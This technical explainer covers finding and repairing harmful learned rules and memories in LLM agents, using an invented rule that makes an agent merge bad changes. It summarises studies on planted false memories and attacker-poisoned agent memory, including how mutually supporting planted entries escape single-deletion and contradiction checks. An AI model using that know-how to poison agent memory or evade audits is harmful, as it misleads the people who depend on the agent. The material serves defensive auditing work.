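Suppose the hypothetical team has found the rule about failing tests. It can easily delete that entry, but by now the memory may also hold several entries derived from it that give the same advice in other words. If the team tests these entries one at a time, each one can look harmless.

### Why deleting one entry can show no harm

Say the memory holds the original rule and one descendant, which says that network tests often fail for no reason. When the software retrieves both, either one is enough to make the agent merge a bad change:

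| Entries in memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Original only | 70% |
| Descendant only | 70% |
| Both | 70% |

Deleting either entry alone leaves success at 70%, so a paired replay of each deletion would correctly show no effect, no matter how many runs the team ran.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that this happens with any two harmful entries that can stand in for each other. They measure each entry's effect in other combinations too, using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the entries to an empty memory in random order and charging each one with the change in success when it arrives. Whichever comes first lowers success from 80% to 70%, and the other changes nothing. Each comes first half the time, so the value of each entry is:

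½ × (70% − 80%) + ½ × (70% − 70%) = −5 points

The two values add up to the full 10 points of harm. If there are r interchangeable copies, each gets 1/r of the harm, so five copies would get 2 points each.

Smaller shares take more data to detect. To measure one entry's 5 points, the team must run all four combinations in the table about 620 times each, or 2,480 runs in total. Testing the removal of both entries together takes only 580 runs, because the full 10-point effect reappears. A team that suspects a group of entries should therefore test the whole group first. The Shapley value is more useful when nobody knows which entries belong together.

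MeClear applies it to the five memories that the software retrieves for a question:

1. Freeze the set, so that hiding one memory doesn't bring in another.
2. Hide each memory in turn and see whether the answer improves.
3. Add the memories in 16 random orders and average each one's effect. Flag those that lower the score by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Hide the worst flagged memory, then the worst two, and so on. Keep the smallest set that gives the largest confirmed improvement.

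MeClear hides memories only for the current question and leaves them in the store, because a memory that misleads on one question may help with another.

In a test on 745 cases built from long conversations, Yang and colleagues planted 1,115 false memories. MeClear found 85.9% of them, and the agent then answered correctly in 82.3% of cases. Deleting one memory at a time found 38.3% and restored the correct answer in 56.8% of cases. The gap in restored answers was widest when either of two planted memories could cause the error on its own. In those cases, MeClear restored 68.4% of answers, while deleting one memory at a time restored 6.3%.

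MeClear identified exactly the right set in only 47.0% of cases. ContextCite, another method that tests many combinations, restored 81.5% of answers, so the benefit probably comes mostly from testing combinations rather than from the Shapley value.

The planted harms also caused failures much more consistently than the invented rule does. Yang and colleagues kept about 15% of the faults they generated, choosing ones that reliably turned a right answer into a wrong one. For a single false memory, the agent had to be right in two trials without it and wrong in two trials with it. A situation where the invented rule fires would pass that filter about 6% of the time (0.8² × 0.3²). Even with perfect measurements, MeClear's 0.05 threshold would miss the rule once it had a descendant, because two copies score exactly 0.05 each and three score 0.033.

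*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same masking when removing memories planted by an attacker. The attacks initially worked 50% to 83% of the time. Removing the memories that looked worst in single-deletion replays lowered this to between 28% and 48%. Adding a search for memories that contradict similar ones lowered it to between 0% and 10%.

But the combined method broke down in a question-answering task when planted memories grew from 20% to 25% of the store. The attacks then worked 40% to 70% of the time after cleaning, probably because the planted memories supported one another. Descendants of a single rule would agree from the start, so a search for contradictions might never flag them.

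### Tracing descendants through records of origin

A team can also look for the rule's descendants without measuring harm, by tracing where each entry came from. For each episode, the log has to list the rules the agent retrieved and the memories it wrote, along with the entries each memory came from or replaced. The team starts at the harmful rule and follows these links forward to every later episode and lesson that may depend on it.

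According to *Always-On Agents*, memory systems rarely find and remove every copy of a rule, and manual deletion typically removes the entry a user can see but not the summaries made from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that six existing memory systems kept 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries in use after a source was deleted, corrected or invalidated. MemoRepair follows recorded links from the source to the entries derived from it and withdraws them all, so with complete records it left none in use. But one missing link can hide every entry further down the chain, and 17.7% of affected entries stayed in use when the records lacked 1% of the links. With 5% missing, the share was 61.8%.

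Tracing can also flag far too many lessons. If the rule sits in a file that the agent loads in every session, every later lesson is possibly derived from it. Following only the episodes where the agent applied the rule gives a shorter list, but the team may not know about all of those episodes.

Following links forward also misses the episodes that led to the rule. The invented agent still has records of those episodes, and although none of them states the rule, a model reviewing them could write it again.

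*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with 456 private facts in long conversations. After the messages that stated a fact were deleted, a model could still work it out from the remaining evidence in 85% to 99% of cases. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a language model left 39% to 76% of the facts recoverable. On average, three well-chosen deletions would have been enough, but they had to remove at least one message from each of the roughly 16 combinations that revealed a fact. For a learned rule, the team should also follow the links back to the source episodes, and either exclude those episodes from future lesson-writing or add the missing condition to them.

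### Rollback repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use records of origin to repair an agent after a known faulty memory has led to a wrong answer. Their method, *dependency-guided rollback repair*, has five steps:

1. Build a graph from the log that links memories to claims, plans, tool calls, answers and later memories.
2. Mark everything that depends on the faulty memory. A step doesn't count just because it came later.
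3. Unmark anything with independent support, such as a claim that also cites an unaffected tool result.
4. Delete the faulty memory, set aside the unsupported memories derived from it, and discard the unsupported steps.
5. Rerun the affected steps that the final answer needs, using the repaired memory.

They tested it on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They also loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request, to see whether the failure returned. Multiplying the two results gives the share of cases in which the repair worked and lasted:

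| Repair | Answer corrected | Of those, failed again | Corrected and lasting | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | about 63% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair, rerunning most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | about 78% | 24.0 |
| Repair planned by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | about 68% | 9.8 |
| Erasing the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | about 33% | 4.0 |

Rollback repair corrected the most answers, but the failure returned less often after the language model's repairs. This may depend on the model, since the reverse was true with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Rerunning most steps did best overall, at about four times the cost.

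The experiment hardly tested the removal of derived memories. Of 143 that might have needed removal, 141 had independent support, and the method set aside none of the 143. Its support check is lenient, because a memory passes with a single unaffected source. The method also sets a derived memory aside only if the text repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. The rule about failing tests contains no such detail, so memories derived from it could easily stay in use.

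Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done. The invented team still has to review the changes the agent merged, though it can use the same records to find them.

### Deleting, quarantining, rewriting or restoring

Once the team has its list of entries, it can deal with them in four ways:

| Method | What happens | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The entry disappears from memory | Any good the rule did, and a record of what it said |
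| Quarantine | The entry stays on file, but the agent can't retrieve it | Any good the rule did, until the team decides what to do |
| Rewriting | The rule gains its missing condition | Time for testing, and some benefit if the condition is too narrow |
| Restoring | The whole memory returns to a version from before the rule | Everything useful the agent has learned since |

Deleting the entry does little harm unless it holds something the agent needs. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), removing a valid memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points on questions that required it. Those questions were an extreme case because the agent had little other information to use. The rule about failing tests also has some value when a test really is unreliable.

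Quarantine is safer while the team is still investigating. MemoRepair withdraws every affected entry before repairing any, then rebuilds entries from unaffected sources and puts back those that pass its checks. On tool-use tasks where the source had been corrected, trying to rebuild every candidate restored 48.8% of them. Trying only a selection restored 45.1% of all candidates with 57% of the effort. In both cases, more than half of the candidates stayed out of use, including some that may have been harmless.

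Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, label entries instead of removing them. An entry can be active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded, and when its label changes, the change passes along links to the entries that depend on it. In a test with 300 questions, passing the labels along reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the benchmark supplied all the links. Labels may also not be enough if the agent can still read the old text. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases where an outdated memory affected the answer even though the agent recognised the newer one. For a harmful rule, the software should keep the old wording out of the prompt.

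Rewriting the rule keeps the most value, but the team has to know which condition is missing. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) argues that a correction works only if the memory still holds the material needed to rederive the conclusion. If the invented agent kept only the sentence "network tests often fail for no reason", the team couldn't tell which failures the agent's own changes had caused. They would need the original episodes, with their code and test logs.

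A corrected rule can also lose its new condition when memories are automatically rewritten. *Memory Is a Derivation* followed memories through repeated rewriting. With one model, Gemma, one measure of distortion rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round, and another rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The team should lock the corrected wording, or at least test it again after each rewrite.

Restoring an earlier version removes every descendant written since then, including those the records missed, but it also removes every other lesson written in that time. At ten lessons a day, going back seven months discards about 2,100 lessons, of which only about 25 would be flagged descendants at the rate used earlier.

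Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, suggest keeping a permanent log of raw episodes beside the editable memory, so that an agent can check its lessons against what happened and correct them. They haven't tested the design. After a team restores an earlier version of the memory, the agent could use the log to relearn useful lessons lost in the restore, provided the team leaves out the episodes that the bad rule influenced.

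For the invented rule, it is probably best to first quarantine the original and all suspected descendants, then add the missing condition to the original, and return the others only after testing them. Restoring makes more sense if the records of origin are poor or the bad advice has spread through much of the memory, which is also when Tan and colleagues suggest it.

### Checking the repair

The team should replay the triggering situations with a fresh agent that has only the repaired memory, and compare it with an agent that never had the rule. Situations where the change itself caused the test failure are again the most informative, because the agent succeeds in 30% of them with the rule and 80% without it. If descendants of the rule remain in memory and still cause half of the mistakes, the repaired agent will succeed in 55%. Telling 55% from 80% takes about 51 scenarios per agent, compared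 with about 1,090 for a realistic mix of the situations that trigger the rule.

A good result may only mean that the software failed to retrieve a surviving copy of the rule. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the private facts in the ordinary way, models using one of their memory systems answered correctly only 17% to 29% of the time. The same models answered at least 97% correctly when given the surviving evidence directly. The invented team should likewise put the remaining entries about failing tests directly into the prompt and check whether the agent repeats the mistake.

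For a strict test, the team can compare the edited memory with one rebuilt without the deleted entry. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) found that the edited and rebuilt memories produced the same response in 77 of 96 histories. In one history, the edited, rebuilt and original memories all produced the answer 37, when the right answer was 38. Agreement with the rebuilt memory shows that the deletion worked as intended, but the team has to check separately that the answers are right.

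Checking repairs in only one way lets bad ones through. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format of repaired entries, 88.6% of the bad ones passed. When they checked only how the entries performed on tasks, 29.8% of the bad ones passed. The full set of checks caught every bad repair.

The team also needs to check that the repair preserved what it wanted to keep. Wang, Yu and colleagues count how many harmless memories remain active after a repair, and their method kept all of them in the constructed cases. But an entry can remain in memory while the agent stops using it well, so the team should also run ordinary tasks, especially those where the old rule helped. A repair that stops bad merges may also make the agent hold back good changes, causing needless delays.

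## Spending a fixed audit budget and reporting its limits

A team has to know which rule is at fault before it can repair it. Suppose the team in our example doesn't suspect any particular rule. The agent's memory holds 500 learned rules, and the team has a budget of 20,000 replay runs, which is as many episodes as the agent handles in 20 days.

### Why an equal split finds almost nothing

Split equally, the budget buys 40 runs per rule, or 20 pairs. If a rule is as harmful as the one about failing tests, and 12% of pairs are discordant, the team should expect:

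20 × 12% = 2.4 discordant pairs

An exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with so few discordant pairs. If a rule has no effect, five discordant pairs all point the same way 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time, so the smallest significant result is six pairs that all point the same way. With 20 pairs, the test detects the harmful rule only about 1.5% of the time. Suppose again that 20 of the 500 rules are this harmful and the rest are harmless. The audit would miss all 20 about three times in four, even before any correction for testing 500 rules. Giving every rule a full-size test of 92 pairs would take 92,000 runs.

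One alternative is to test many rules in the same run. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes including or leaving out each skill at random, independently of the others, and comparing results with and without it. This also averages each rule's effect over different combinations of the other rules. For example, a rule to verify results may do harm only when another rule already includes the same check.

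If the invented team ran 20,000 ordinary tasks this way, a rule that applies to 1% of them would be relevant in about 200, and the agent would have the rule in half of those. The chance of detecting the harm would rise to about 38%, but correcting for 500 tests would lower it back to about 1%, so the team would have to concentrate its runs on fewer rules.

### Ranking the rules

The team can rank rules by how much damage each could do before anyone noticed:

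possible damage = firings per day × days until an error shows × cost of one error

All four rules are invented examples. The logs show how often each rule fires, and people who know the work estimate the other values. Here a bad merge has a harm of 1, and an irreversible error has a much higher value.

| Rule | Firings per day | Days until an error shows | Cost of one error | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
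| Delete backups older than 30 days before moving a database | 0.1 | 90 | 100 | 900 |
| Accept a change if a failed test passes on a rerun | 10 | 60 | 1 | 600 |
| Retry a dropped connection three times | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Write code comments in the present tense | 300 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 |

Ranking by frequency alone would reverse this order. The score estimates how much harm a rule would do if it were wrong, not whether it is wrong. Suppose the team sets aside the 200 rules with the lowest scores, and four of the 20 harmful rules are among them.

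### Screening by reading and by scenarios

Reading the other 300 rules uses no replay runs, but it is a poor way to decide which ones are good. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 which of two skills would help an agent more. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, no better than guessing. When the skills differed by at least five points in measured benefit, it picked the better one only 15.8% of the time.

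Accuracy rose to 73.8% when the judge had three criteria: whether a skill names specific ways to fail, gives concrete remedies and lists risky actions to avoid. Huang and colleagues seem to have drawn these criteria from the same pairs, so the judge may do less well on new ones. The criteria are still somewhat informative, because skills written with them scored higher in all nine settings tested.

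Looking for flaws, by contrast, flags too much. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 575 skills for contradictions, such as instructions that describe a sorting step the code doesn't perform, and found at least one in about two thirds of the skills. In tasks built around such flaws, three models followed the flaw and failed in 12%, 24% and 30% of runs.

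The team therefore reads each rule to find its unstated condition, then writes ten scenarios where that condition is false. Running each rule's ten scenarios once with the rule and once without it takes 6,000 runs for all 300 rules. A rule goes on to the next stage if the agent succeeds at least three fewer times with it than without it.

The rule about failing tests lowers success from 80% to 30% in its dangerous cases, so a rule like it advances in the audit about 90% of the time. A harmless rule advances about 8% of the time by chance. Lan and Xiao (2026) report similar rates in *Runtime Skill Audit*, where targeted scenarios caught 88% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. Their harmful skills were deliberately malicious, though, and honest mistakes may be harder to provoke.

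The 90% figure also depends on the writers thinking of the dangerous situation. Suppose they think of it for 12 of the 16 remaining harmful rules.

Screening every rule with ordinary firings would exceed the budget. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied a similar two-stage plan for comparing AI models on many types of prompt. The tester samples every type, keeps the most informative 10% to 30%, and uses the rest of the budget on those. Lee recommends at least 10 × ln(number of types) comparisons per type in the first stage. For 500 rules, that is about 62 pairs each, or 31,000 in total, but the hypothetical team's budget is 10,000. A smaller screen can work with dangerous scenarios because the effect in them is five times as large.

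In Lee's simulations, the two-stage plan beat an even allocation when a few types accounted for most of the difference, but did worse when the difference was spread across many types. On real human judgments, the gains were small or absent. The invented plan also depends on a few rules causing most of the harm.

### What the plan finds and misses

Each rule that passes the screen gets 150 new replay pairs. The team judges these rules on the new results alone, controlling the false discovery rate at 5%.

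| Stage | Runs | Harmful rules left | Harmless rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 0 | 20 | 480 |
| Ranking | 0 | 16 | 284 |
| Dangerous scenarios | 6,000 | 11 | 22 |
| Full replays | 9,900 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

The plan finds about ten of the 20 harmful rules, while the equal split would find 0.3 on average. The plan misses four rules because of their low ranking, about five during screening, and one during the replays.

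These results depend heavily on how repeatable the agent is. The 12% discordance assumes that identical copies disagree in 2% of pairs. If they disagree in 20%, the replay stage finds about 3 of its 11 harmful rules instead of 10.

The plan would also miss a harmful rule that has a duplicate in memory, unless the team groups rules that give similar advice and withholds each group as a whole.

The remaining 4,100 runs go to checks that don't depend on the ranking or on the writers' imagination:

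- **Random firings (1,300 runs).** The team draws 650 firings at random from all the rules it didn't replay, and runs each with and without its rule. If gains and losses balance, the average harm per firing is below about 0.9 points with 95% confidence. This won't expose the nine harmful rules still in that group, which together lower the average by only about 0.2 points if all the rules fire equally often. It would probably expose harm of 2.3 points or more per firing spread across the whole group.
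- **Planted rules (400 runs).** Someone outside the audit writes 20 rules with known faults and mixes them into the screen.
- **Open search (2,400 runs).** This pays for one search for failures of unknown cause, provided the team can make dangerous tasks about ten times as common as in real work.

The team uses the planted rules to measure how much the screen misses. *VERDI* (2026), a study of models that predict how an environment will behave, measured its screen's misses directly by testing every candidate. The screen kept 94% of the useful changes with 43% of the resources needed to test everything. The invented team doesn't have the budget to test every rule, and a random sample would contain too few harmful ones. In Jarmak's example, a sample contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 20 planted rules, the team should catch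 about 14, which still leaves a 95% interval of 46% to 88% for the detection rate.

### What a clean result permits

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose the agent goes through n independent trials without one, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

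When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3/n

If the agent follows the backup rule in 300 independent scenarios and never deletes a backup that someone still needs, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rule fires once every ten days, so that means at most one such loss in 1,000 days, provided the scenarios resemble real cases. (For small n, the approximation is somewhat too high.)

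A report that gives a result of zero should also give this upper limit. For example, Fan and colleagues report zero false alarms for SkillGuard, which checks for outdated skills, with an upper limit of 0.6% on the false alarm rate.

The limit doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur compares how likely the result is under two possible failure rates. With 458 clean trials:

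if the rate is 1%: 0.99⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 1.0%

if the rate is 0.5%: 0.995⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 10%

The clean result is ten times as likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by ten. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 9%.

Detecting rarer failures takes far more trials. The table applies Kaur's formula to a test of 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts.

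| Rates compared | Chance of 520 clean trials at the higher rate | Change in odds from 520 clean trials | Clean trials for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 14-fold | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |

At a rate of 0.1%, more than half of such tests come back clean. After a clean test, someone who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 43%.

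A single failure isn't always evidence of a higher failure rate. One failure in 520 trials favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. But when the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

How much evidence a team needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Kaur's analysis, the required change in odds equals the starting odds that something is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept something bad than to reject something good. If keeping a bad backup rule is 100 times worse than discarding a good one, and the odds start even, the team needs a 100-fold change. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, that takes 915 clean trials. If only one rule in 25 is bad at the start, the team needs only about a fourfold change, which takes 284 clean trials.

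### A short reporting form

Kaur looked through nine public documents on leading AI models and found only one result that gave both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. Readers can't calculate any of these limits without them. A team could attach a form like this to each audit, with the counts for each rule (all entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Memory version | Snapshot 412, with 500 rules, the model's name and the tool versions |
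| Smallest effect detectable | About 9 points per firing with 80% power, if identical copies disagree in 2% of pairs |
| Trigger rates covered | 0.5% and above from 30 days of real firings; written scenarios below that |
| Rules not tested | 200 not screened; another 267 screened but not replayed individually |
| Scoring error | Reviewers rechecked 66 episodes scored as successes and found 3 failures |
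| Delay | Each run ends at the merge; repeated tests catch intermittent faults, but other late faults go unscored |
| Expiry | 45 days, or the first change of model, tools or retrieval software |

The 0.5% figure comes from the replay stage, where a rule has to fire five times a day to supply 150 situations in a month. The backup rule fires far too rarely for that, so any claim about it is based on scenarios.

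Lee recommends calling a comparison "underpowered" when the test was too small, because "no difference" suggests that the two versions are equal. For the 267 rules that triggered no alarm in ten scenarios, the team can say only that it found no large effect in the situations its writers thought of.

The share of pairs that count against a skill isn't the share of tasks it harms, as Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills. In the noisiest replay example, 24% of pairs counted against the rule, although it lowered the chance of success by the same 10 percentage points in every situation. The form should therefore give the average effect, and any claim about how many situations a rule harms needs repeated runs in each one. Zhang also asks evaluators to define what counts as a trigger, because the trigger rate can differ depending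 on whether they count retrieving a rule, loading it or following it.

### How often to repeat the audit

The invented agent writes ten lessons a day. If 4% are as harmful as the rule about failing tests, and an audit finds half of those, then 0.2 findable harmful rules enter memory each day. With T days between audits, an average of 0.1 × T are present at any time, and each causes one extra failure a day. Suppose a failure costs as much as 100 replay runs. The daily cost, measured in runs, is:

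harm from findable rules + cost of auditing = 10 × T + 20,000 / T

The total is lowest when audits are about 45 days apart, where the two parts are equal. In that time the agent writes 450 new rules, so the next audit is about as large as the first. The exact interval matters little, since auditing every 30 days raises the total by only about 8%. If each failure cost ten times as much, the best interval would be about 14 days.

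Dating an audit result isn't enough, because the result can become outdated overnight. This can happen when the agent rewrites a rule, since the audit of the old wording doesn't cover the new wording. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills 30 times without any feedback on how well they worked. The agent solved 75.3% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts with the original skills, and 63.2% with the rewritten ones. Fourteen tasks became unsolvable within 16 attempts, while only two became solvable.

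Software updates are another cause. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 software releases that each made part of a stored set of skills obsolete. The median release left 92 lines outdated. Nothing warned the agent, which could still load and follow the old advice. The study selected releases that had this effect, so many ordinary updates may do no damage. When six leading models tried to update the skills, their average scores ranged from 30% to 70% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and needless edits. According to *Always-On Agents*, almost no memory system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it.

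Changing the model can alter the effect of every rule. When Huang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to six models, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 9.5 points. Another skill helped some models but made GPT-5.4 two points worse. After a model change, the team should rerun the scenario screen on all 300 high-ranking rules, which takes six days' worth of the agent's normal workload. After a single rule changes, the team can rerun its ten scenarios the same day, since that takes only 20 runs.
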